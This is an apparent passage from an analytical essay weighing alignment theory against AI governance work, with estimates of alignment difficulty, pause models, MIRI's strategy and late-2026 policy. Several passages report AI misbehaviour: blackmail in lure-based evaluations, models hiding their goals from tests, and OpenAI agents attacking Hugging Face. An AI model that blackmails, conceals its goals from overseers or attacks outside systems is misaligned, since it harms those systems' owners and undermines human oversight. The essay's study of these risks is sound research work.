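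A commenter on Ladish's essay defended the proposal by arguing that people can tell which of two plans is more dignified even when both seem to leave the chance of survival at zero. That may work for deciding whether to run an extra safety test. It helps less with theory, where researchers can recognise a clearer definition as progress but cannot tell whether it contributes one bit or a thousandth of a bit.

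### Working where success is still possible

Ladish preferred an idea from the card game *Magic: The Gathering*. A player who is losing badly works out which cards, called "outs", could still win the game, and plays as if they will draw one. Ladish thought this amounted to Yudkowsky's strategy but was less depressing. Delaney applies the idea to timelines, citing the logistic curve, but the idea also applies to difficulty. The pessimist in the example gets most of theory's value from the moderate case, so they should choose problems whose solutions would help there.

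They should still give moderate difficulty a weight of 15%. If they plan as though it were certain, they will value theory at 0.060, more than four times their own estimate of 0.013. The error grows if they make several such assumptions. A theorist might assume that agency has a simple description, that AI will arrive late and that developers will change how they build it. If each assumption has a 15% chance of being true and they are independent, the chance that all three are true is about 1 in 300. Several commenters also objected that a card player knows which cards are left in the deck, whereas nobody knows all the ways humanity might survive. Someone who bets everything on one way could ruin others they hadn't noticed.

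Ladish answered that looking for outs may take up most of the work. He also thought it legitimate to work on one necessary part of a plan even if the other parts will probably fail. That argument applies reasonably well to theory, if the theorist really believes the part is necessary.

A better reply to the pessimist is that 80% is a high probability to put on extreme difficulty. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* argues that Yudkowsky has held a series of dramatic and confident beliefs about technology, of which the older ones proved wrong and the rest at least look overconfident. Pessimists also disagree with one another. In an informal 2021 survey, five MIRI researchers gave estimates of the risk ranging from 66% to 98%. Raising the odds of survival by a tenth would add about 2.2 percentage points to the probability of survival at the lowest of those estimates and 0.2 at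 the highest.

Evidence that alignment is easier than expected can raise one person's estimate of theory's value and lower another's. If the pessimist moves ten percentage points of probability from extreme to moderate difficulty, their estimate rises by about 40%. If the person with more balanced beliefs moves ten points from moderate to easy, their estimate falls by 17%.

### How hard does alignment look in 2026?

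Chris Olah, a researcher at Anthropic, drew a scale of how hard AI safety might be. It runs from trivial through the steam engine, the Apollo programme and P versus NP (an unsolved problem about the limits of computation) to impossible. *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* (2026) estimates the work behind each comparison. Making steam engines safe took 15,000 to 30,000 person-years, and rocketry up to the end of Apollo took about 3.5 million. AI safety has had between 3,600 and 27,000 so far. The essay concludes that alignment is probably harder than steam-engine safety, easier than Apollo, and 10% to 20% done.

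Its central estimate is that 10,000 person-years have been done so far, which leaves 40,000 to 90,000. At the 2025 headcount of about 1,100 people, that would take another 36 to 82 years. These numbers are very rough because the author got most of them by asking language models, whose ranges didn't always overlap.

Of the essay's comparisons, P versus NP is the most relevant to theory. Mathematicians have spent only 3,000 to 6,000 person-years on the problem, but few people are able to work on it and it seems to need a new idea. The essay says alignment would be this kind of problem only if it depended on an abstract advance, perhaps in agent foundations, that hardly anyone is pursuing. It argues that this is doubtful, because engineers in most fields achieve safety by adding many layers of precautions. But its figures suggest that theory could be essential to an easier problem too. Thermodynamics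 accounted for only 500 to 1,200 of the person-years spent on steam-engine safety, yet the essay says engineers couldn't have done the safety work well without most of that theory.

In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Hubinger (2025) thinks that most current language models are "pretty well aligned" but that alignment could still be as hard as the Apollo program. Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that stress-tests the company's alignment work, argues that developers have met only the easy versions of the hard problems. They can still read what a model did and judge whether it was wrong, and the misaligned models they have found were bad at hiding their misalignment. In early 2024, he gave a 20% to 25% chance of catastrophe from training AI on long real-world tasks, such as running a company, because this kind of training rewards gaining resources and power. It was still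 his greatest worry in late 2025, when developers had barely begun to train models this way.

Hubinger is pessimistic about alignment, but he doesn't turn to agent foundations. He wants researchers to predict which goals a training process will produce. A theory of trained agents might answer that question, but he proposes to study it mainly through experiments on deliberately misaligned models.

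His colleague Jan Leike is more hopeful. *Alignment is not solved* (Leike, 2026) describes tests in which one AI tries to lure another into misbehaving and a third judges the result. Anthropic's models improved steadily on these tests during 2025. After the company trained them on a modest amount of purpose-made data, behaviour such as blackmail fell to essentially zero. Leike thinks people need an AI that is as good as they are at alignment research and that they can trust to do it, and that they don't need to align a superintelligence themselves. He concedes that researchers are still working "on easy mode", because they can understand what their models produce, and that nobody has solved alignment for models they can't understand.

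Test scores like these are weaker evidence than they look, because developers fix the faults that their tests reveal, and scores would improve even if other faults remained. In January 2026, Leike rated a recent OpenAI model about as well aligned as Anthropic's best. Six months later, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. He hadn't rated those agents, but the attack shows how quickly good results can go out of date. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) gives a more cautious account, in which models become better aligned as they become more capable, but not fast enough to match the higher stakes.

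Some researchers have gone further than Leike. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that Adrià Garriga-Alonso left his AI safety job in December 2025 because he saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work. He thinks present methods will be enough because models learn a good deal about human values from human writing, and because AI improves gradually enough for developers to fail many times and learn from it. David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, lowered his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even with no further progress on alignment.

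Changes of that size greatly affect theory's value, because G can't exceed the risk that would remain without theory. If Dalrymple's risk is also the most that a theory could remove, the limit on G has fallen by a factor of about seven. For theory's value to stay the same, M would have to rise from 0.15 in the moderate case to slightly more than 1, which is impossible.

G could be well below that limit if the remaining risk comes from carelessness. Stuart Russell, a computer science professor cited in Transformer, believes safe AI is possible but that companies won't build it without regulation. Greenblatt thinks misalignment risk could fall to 7% with enough political will and investment. If developers already have adequate methods and don't apply them, another method will do little good.

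MIRI's staff remain far more pessimistic. *Transcript* (gustaf 2026) records a debate held that August between Yudkowsky and Geoffrey Irving, a former researcher at the UK's AI Security Institute. Yudkowsky suggested that aligning superintelligence was beyond current human institutions or anything close to them, and Irving signalled strong disagreement. In TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), Aaron Scher of MIRI says that building superintelligence with present methods would go "catastrophically wrong". Scher also cites a survey in which AI researchers gave a median estimate of around 10% for the chance that AI kills everyone.

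Leike, Hubinger and Greenblatt all expect the hardest problems to come with systems more capable than people, and researchers have little direct evidence about such systems. The results so far are a good reason to doubt that current models are almost impossible to align, but a much weaker reason to think alignment is easy rather than moderately difficult.

### Could theory show how hard the problem is?

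Since so much depends on how difficult alignment is, theorists could usefully try to measure that difficulty. Mathematicians haven't solved P versus NP, but they have proved that three broad lines of attack can't settle it. A similar result for alignment might show that no test of a certain kind can detect a system that hides its goals. Developers could then stop relying on such tests, even if nobody had a replacement.

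A result showing that alignment is extremely hard would also strengthen the case for halting AI development. Suppose that in this extreme case theorists have a 5% chance of proving the difficulty convincingly, and that a proof raises the chance of a halt that averts the catastrophe by ten percentage points. For someone who gives the extreme case a probability of 0.2, this adds about 0.001 to the value of theory, about a third of its direct value of 0.0029. For the pessimist, it adds 0.0038, nearly three times the pessimist's direct value of 0.0013. Pessimists may therefore have more reason to study why alignment is hard than to try to finish a theory that solves it.

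Experiments can also provide evidence that the hard problems of alignment are real, which is partly why Hubinger values deliberately misaligned models. An official deciding whether to support a halt would probably find a demonstration on a working model easier to understand than a theorem about ideal agents. But a demonstration shows only that one method failed on one model, and developers can respond by adjusting the method. A theorem that ruled out a class of methods would be harder to dismiss, as long as its assumptions held for the systems developers were building.

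## When does governance work become the better use of effort?

Governance work can prevent a catastrophe without any help from theorists, for example if a government stops a dangerous training run. It can also help theory, because a pause gives theorists more time, which raises the maturity factor M, and a law that makes developers use proven safety methods raises the use factor U. So another year of lobbying might achieve more than another year of mathematics, even for someone who cares only about finishing a theory and getting developers to use it.

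### What a two-year pause does for theory

Suppose transformative AI is three years away and a pause would delay it by two more. Fifty theorists would do another 100 researcher-years of work, bringing their total from 450 to 550 and raising M from 7% to just over 10%. Without the pause, one extra researcher-year raises M by 0.038 percentage points. The pause raises it by 3.5 points, about 90 times as much. A person-year of governance work therefore raises M as much in expectation as a researcher-year does if it increases the chance of the pause by 1.1 percentage points.

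The break-even point is about the same for arrival in 10 or 25 years, because it depends mainly on how much work theorists do during the pause. If the pause doubled the field to 100 people while it lasted, M would reach 13% and the break-even point would fall to 0.6 points. If the only theorists were the eight people in the 2025 headcount, the break-even point would be more than six points.

Even 0.6 percentage points is a lot for one person to add to the chance of a pause. According to the same headcount, about 500 people work in non-technical AI safety. Together they can't raise the chance by more than 100 points, so they can't average more than 0.2 points each in one year. If helping theorists finish were the only benefit of governance work, very few people should choose it over theory.

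A pause could do more for theory if it also made a mature theory more likely to fit the systems developers build and to arrive in time for their engineers to use it. Suppose A and U rise as they would if AI arrived in five years instead of three. Their product then rises from 0.030 to about 0.046, and the break-even point falls to 0.4 points. A law can also raise U alone. In the ten-year case, a law that raised U from 0.5 to 0.7 would break even at 0.3 points. In the three-year case, it might raise U only from 0.3 to 0.4, since legislators can make managers accept a burden but can't give engineers more time. It would then break even at 1.6 points, making it less useful to theorists than the pause.

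A pause makes the whole theory programme more valuable, but it doesn't necessarily make adding another theorist more valuable. If we count only the change in effort, an extra researcher-year raises M by 18% less after a two-year pause, because the field has done more work by the deadline. If we also count the higher values of A and U, the extra researcher-year is worth 25% more.

### The direct benefit of delay

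In *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, McAleese (2022) guessed that superintelligent AI built immediately would carry a 50% risk of existential catastrophe, and that each year of alignment research would lower that risk by about one percentage point. Delay also leaves humanity exposed for longer to other dangers that a safe superintelligence might remove, so by his reasoning delay reduces overall risk only if those dangers add less than one point a year. Asteroids, supervolcanoes and other natural risks add about 0.0001 points a year. Toby Ord's estimate for engineered pandemics, about 1 in 30 over a century, is higher but still comes to only 0.03 points a year.

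McAleese's one percentage point a year is a guess, and he warned that some of the gain could be lost, since computing hardware that accumulates during a pause might allow a sudden jump in capability afterwards, and a war could increase the risk from AI. But if he is roughly right, a two-year pause lowers the risk by about two points. In the three-year case, with a counterfactual gain G of 0.1, the extra work by theorists lowers it by only 0.01 points. Counting both benefits, a person-year of governance work matches a researcher-year if it raises the chance of the pause by 0.006 points, or about 1 in 17,500.

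That is almost 200 times easier to meet than the original break-even point, and nearly all of the difference comes from research other than theory. The case for governance work over theory therefore depends mostly on what experimenters, testers and security staff would do with the time.

### Long halts

If theory needs at least eight years of serial work, a two-year pause does not raise M in the three-year case, because AI still arrives after five years. A five-year pause would give researchers just enough time and raise M from zero to 15%, and a ten-year pause would raise it to 20%. If the minimum is equally likely to be zero, eight or 20 years, the two-year pause raises M from 2% to 3.5% and the ten-year pause raises it to 13%.

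With an eight-year minimum, theory and governance work depend on each other in the three-year case, because an extra year of theory helps only if there is a long halt. If the chance of a ten-year halt is 10%, the extra year adds about 0.002 percentage points to M on average. A person-year of governance work would match that by raising the chance of the halt by just 0.009 percentage points.

Long halts matter most to people who think alignment is extremely hard. The pessimist in the difficulty example thought the extreme case was 80% likely and gave theorists a 0.5% chance of finishing in that case. If a long halt raised that chance to 10%, the pessimist's value for theory (M × G) would rise more than sixfold, from 0.013 to about 0.086.

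Whether a halt could do that depends on why the problem is extremely hard. It could if the main obstacle is serial time, for example if researchers need several decades to discover one mistake after another. If the obstacle is the sheer amount of work, a halt would help very little. If each doubling of effort adds a third of a percentage point, reaching 10% would take 28 doublings. A pessimist who thinks the amount of work is the obstacle needs the halt to produce better researchers, or a route to safety other than a theory.

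The advice to wait for a moratorium before starting slow theory projects is sound if the moratorium is long enough. Suppose a ten-year moratorium begins in three years. Theorists who start now would accumulate 950 researcher-years and reach an M of 20%, while those who wait would accumulate 800 and reach 17%. Waiting therefore lowers M by three percentage points but frees 150 researcher-years for more urgent work. If the moratorium has only a 10% chance of happening, the expected loss is 0.3 points.

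The advice is worse if the halt ends before new work can mature, and nobody will know in advance how long it will last. The halt might also begin when few people remember how earlier approaches failed. It would be reasonable to keep a small group working on definitions, the part of the research that most needs to be done in sequence, and let the others wait. The field has only a few dozen theorists worldwide, so it is already close to that size.

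### Why MIRI gave up on theory

MIRI made the best-known switch from theory to governance. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Brian and Sabine Atkins founded the institute in 2000 to build smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, assuming that a more intelligent system would also be more moral. Yudkowsky decided that this was wrong, and around 2003 MIRI turned to the alignment problem. From about 2006 to 2012 it mostly built communities of people interested in existential risk and better reasoning.

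MIRI made agent foundations its focus in 2013 and began an engineering-heavy programme in 2017. In 2020 it judged that this programme had largely failed, and Nate Soares explained that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to continue. MIRI spent the next two years looking for better plans. It supported its theorists on a small scale, and the agent foundations team stayed the same size because nobody tried to expand it.

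In 2023 MIRI made policy and public communication its priorities for two reasons, which correspond to two terms in the break-even calculation. Its leaders had lost hope that anyone would find a technical solution in time, which lowers M. They also thought a halt had become more achievable. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had impressed some of them more than expected, and politicians and the public had taken warnings about extinction more seriously than they expected. In a poll that autumn, most of MIRI's researchers gave a median of nine years until artificial general intelligence.

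MIRI wanted the major governments to agree to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI until people understood it far better. Yudkowsky's minimum was an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large new training runs, under an international agreement "with actual teeth". If governments weren't ready for that, MIRI wanted them to build an "off switch", the legal and technical means to impose a halt later. MIRI wrote that policy efforts seemed "very unlikely to save us", but that every other plan it knew of seemed even less likely to succeed.

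This compares two small probabilities and provides little evidence about agent foundations itself. The programme that MIRI said had failed was the engineering-heavy one that came after agent foundations. MIRI (2024) later judged more broadly that alignment research at MIRI and elsewhere had gone "far too slowly to prevent disaster". Someone with longer timelines could accept MIRI's account of the research and still fund theory.

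Lisa Thiergart, who managed MIRI's research, disagreed with the choice in a footnote to the announcement. She accepted a short-term push on policy but thought research was MIRI's greater advantage in the medium to long term. She wanted technical work that would support regulation, including safety standards and theoretical frameworks based on MIRI's experience with agent foundations. This work would have been for scientific advisers, regulators and decision-makers at AI companies. Over the next one to three years, she expected influencing companies and building a scientific consensus to achieve more than hoping for substantial regulation.

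MIRI partly took her advice. Stewart reported in MIRI's newsletter that it had set up a technical governance team under Thiergart, which started with two people and planned to grow to between five and eight by the end of 2024. The team would examine the limits of companies' safety policies, design alternatives and advise policymakers.

Another critic worried that if MIRI's public message was that alignment is hard, apparent progress by researchers, real or not, could damage MIRI's credibility so much that nobody would listen to its other warnings. A defender of the strategy replied that MIRI had other arguments too, but admitted that they would be much less keen on government intervention without the premise that researchers won't solve alignment in time. The encouraging test results of 2025 and 2026 make the critic's worry more serious, although the attack on Hugging Face partly offset those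 results.

Two years after the change, MIRI held its first fundraiser in six years, with a target of $6 million. MIRI reports that it received $1.8 million from small donors and $1.6 million in matching funds, together a little under 60% of the target. MIRI (2025) planned to spend 2026 helping others raise the alarm rather than producing much new material of its own, and didn't know whether it could afford one or two new communications staff or many more. By October 2026, MIRI had started a news channel called AI StopWatch and updated a memo collecting Chinese statements in favour of international coordination on AI.

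Soares and Yudkowsky have another reason not to rely on theory, even if governments agree to a halt. They believe people shouldn't attempt technical alignment at their present level of intelligence. They would use the time to make humans smarter, perhaps by uploading human minds to computers, and leave alignment to these smarter humans. Under their plan, a halt would help today's theorists much less than the pessimist's 0.086 suggests.

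### Does extra time make AI safer?

Several economists tried in late 2026 to work out what slower development would achieve. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models an AI company that divides its computing power between customers, capability research and safety research. Safety research adds to a stock of knowledge that makes every later model less dangerous. The danger from running a model grows with time, while the danger from each step to a stronger model is the same however fast the company moves. A slower company therefore runs its dangerous models for longer, and is safer overall only if its researchers learn enough in the meantime.

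Gan takes his main numbers from the AI Futures Project. At full speed, the company needs 18 months to get from the Automated Coder to AI that outperforms top experts at virtually everything, with a 75% chance of catastrophe along the way. It can delay by about 12 months before a rival catches up. He asks whether a regulator could promise to respect that deadline and also keep the risk below roughly 1.6% per company per month.

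Without any safety knowledge, running the final model would be about 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows. The logarithm of 57 is about 4.05, and if all computing power goes to safety research, knowledge grows by 0.236 a month on the same scale. The minimum time is therefore

4.05 / (0.236 × a) ≈ 17.2 / a months

where a is the productivity of safety research compared with Gan's central assumption. The regulator has 30 months, made up of the original 18 and the 12 months of delay. If a is below 0.57, no policy can keep both promises. Pausing at a different time or changing the order of the research wouldn't help.

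If research is somewhat more productive than that, a one-year delay works. The company spends the year on safety research alone, then follows its original development path. Its computing power has quadrupled by then, so it can keep to that path with an eighth of it instead of half and put the rest into safety. With a at 0.69, this leaves an 8% chance of catastrophe, compared with 75% at full speed under the central assumption. Customers lose 13% of the value of five years of service.

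How much a pause helps depends on how the company uses its computing power during it. Gan's formulas imply that if the company gives all of it to customers for 12 months, the pause removes about 40% of the later danger, because researchers still learn something from the models in use. If the company instead moves the capability researchers' share of computing power to safety, the pause removes about 89%. Someone lobbying for a pause should therefore care about its terms as well as its length.

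Gan's model can't show that a pause would work this well, because the 8% depends on a judgement by the AI Futures Project. Nobody has measured the productivity of safety research, so Gan derived it from the project's judgement that strict safety cases, which he represents as a 12-month pause, would cut the risk from 75% to 40%.

The model also includes experimental safety research, which, unlike theory, produces knowledge steadily, at a rate that depends on its share of computing power. A year's delay helps people who test models and repair their faults, but it wouldn't be enough for a theory that needs another eight years. Delays of this length therefore strengthen the case for experiments much more than the case for theory, unless AI systems can do most of the theorists' serial work.

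Governments could also reduce the risk without slowing anyone down. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, considers moving computing power from customers to safety research while capability research continues on schedule. If customers give up about two months' worth of service in total, and most of the safety work comes early, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the initial risk is lower. Early work helps most because the knowledge protects people for the rest of the period. A rule like this avoids the objection that slowing down would mean losing the race, but it would give theorists no extra time.

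### Would competing companies slow down?

In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei argued that slowing capability gains could give researchers an extra year or two to work on alignment, study the inner workings of models, and test them. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, soon supported him. More than 1,300 computer scientists signed an open letter asking the US government to back an international effort to develop the tools for pacing.

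Companies that agree in principle to slow down must still decide what to do if their rivals keep going. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) examines when profit-seeking firms would slow down without government intervention. In one pattern it studies, the firm that is behind always races. The leader races until it is a chosen distance ahead of what safety research can handle, then pauses until either safety or its rival catches up. If the firms are level, both pause when they aren't too far ahead of safety and race when they are. Voluntary pacing may therefore break down when capabilities are furthest ahead of safety.

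The model assumes that safety advances at a fixed rate whatever the firms do, so a pause always helps eventually. Gan's work is about the possibility that a pause doesn't help.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) examines why competing companies develop AI faster than they would under a common rule. One reason is that they are competing for commercial leadership, and another is that each company bears only part of the danger it creates. In the paper's main scenario, removing the competition for leadership before addressing the second cause closes more than 90% of the gap in catastrophe risk between racing and coordination. This result favours rules that reduce the reward for being first, or that limit every company's capability research, over attempts to persuade each company that AI is dangerous.

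Investors make the contest harder to end. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) cites an estimate by The Information that Anthropic alone made agreements for up to $517 billion of computing power in the 11 months to August 2026. Much of that is committed for years, and investors expect the return that fast progress would bring. The paper notes that rivals have accepted limits before, as when the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1987 to let each other inspect their missile sites. But it reports that Amodei considers the stronger forms of global agreement unlikely.

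### What governments did in late 2026

On 29 September, President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, have an internal team check the safeguards, hire an outside auditor, and put an independent board committee in charge of oversight. The accord is not legally enforceable, though Trump called it "morally binding", according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that it provides for no common auditor or testing method.

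The companies have started to carry out the accord. On 3 December they met officials and agreed to form the internal teams and hire the auditors by the end of the year, as CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports. They also committed to minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027 and aim to have board committees review compliance by then. A new government task force, the Super Intelligence Force, is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days of its creation on 4 October, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

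None of this gives theorists more time. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* concludes that the accord won't slow the race, because each company can still choose how much of its computing power to use for capability research. The accord could do more to raise U by giving theorists with a usable test somewhere to take it. Auditors need something to test for, and the signatories agreed to develop common standards that might later become law.

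Relations between the United States and China matter more for a long halt, because neither government is likely to stop alone. At their first official talks on AI, in Switzerland in 2024, the Chinese delegation dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and turned the conversation to export controls, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). That November the two governments did agree to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. The Trump administration then showed little interest in further talks until Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed both governments in the spring of 2026.

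After a summit in September, the White House announced a US-China "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November (Berkowitz (2026), *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries would use it to, among other things, warn each other about serious incidents and share good practice for testing models before release, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik (*US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026)). Later that month, Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, according to AsiaOne (*Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). Xi also called for cooperation to keep AI under human control (Rediff, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026)).

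There is little sign that either government wants to move from these modest agreements to a halt. China's Foreign Ministry had dismissed the American executives' calls for pacing as "fear-mongering", according to The Business Times' *Bessent hails ‘very successful’ China talks on AI, trade*. On the day he met Xi, Trump told other Pacific leaders that the United States opposed "anything to control or stifle" the technology and wouldn't allow it (The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026)). In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations suggests that the September summit's limited results may be close to the most that relations between the two countries allow. Even the incident channel would first require each government to make its own companies report serious incidents.

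Still, talks that had almost no support among US policymakers in May led to a formal dialogue by September, partly because of alarm over a single model. A serious accident could move governments again, and they would act faster if somebody had already worked out how to verify a halt. MIRI's case for an "off switch" rests on this kind of preparation, which could be valuable even if the chance of a halt this year is close to zero.

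### Comparing the next year of work

Dividing the effect of non-technical work among the roughly 500 people who do it gives a rough way to compare a year of governance work with a year of theory. If together they raise the chance of a two-year pause by ten percentage points in a year, each person contributes 0.02 points. A total of ten points looks generous after the events of late 2026, and two may be closer. The direct benefit of the pause is just as uncertain. It could be two points, based on McAleese's guess, or 35 points, if a pause does as much good as the AI Futures Project expects from strict safety cases. The table shows how large G would have to be for an extra year of theory to be worth more than a year of governance work, with A and U as in the running example and no minimum serial time.

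| Direct benefit of the pause | Rise in its chance from a year's governance work | G needed, AI in 3 years | G needed, AI in 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 10 points | 0.35 | 0.19 |
| 2 points | 2 points | 0.07 | 0.04 |
| 35 points | 10 points | impossible | impossible |
| 35 points | 2 points | impossible | 0.65 |

Governance work is the better use of effort in the cases marked "impossible", where theory would need a G above 1 to come out ahead. In the last row, theory is better in the ten-year case only if it would remove nearly all of a 75% risk. If a pause lowers the risk by two percentage points and lobbyists have little influence, a G below 0.1 is enough to make theory the better choice.

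Timelines matter less here than the benefit of the pause. Shortening the time to AI's arrival from ten years to three roughly doubles the G that theory needs, while replacing McAleese's estimate of the pause's benefit with the AI Futures Project's multiplies the required G by more than 17. McAleese averaged over decades of ordinary research, whereas the larger figure is for a pause close to the most dangerous period, with much better AI systems to study. People who expect AI soon and expect most of the danger in a short burst near the end therefore have the strongest reason to choose governance work.

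The comparison uses averages, which suits a funder who can pay for either kind of work at a similar cost. The next person may achieve less than the average if others have already taken the best opportunities. An individual theorist also has to consider their own abilities. If they would be only a fifth as effective in governance as the people already doing it, their theory needs a G of about 0.24 in the three-year version of the last row, instead of an impossible value. With an initial risk of 75%, that is demanding but possible. Thiergart's proposal would suit such a person better than lobbying, since regulators and auditors need people who can say precisely what a safety test proves.
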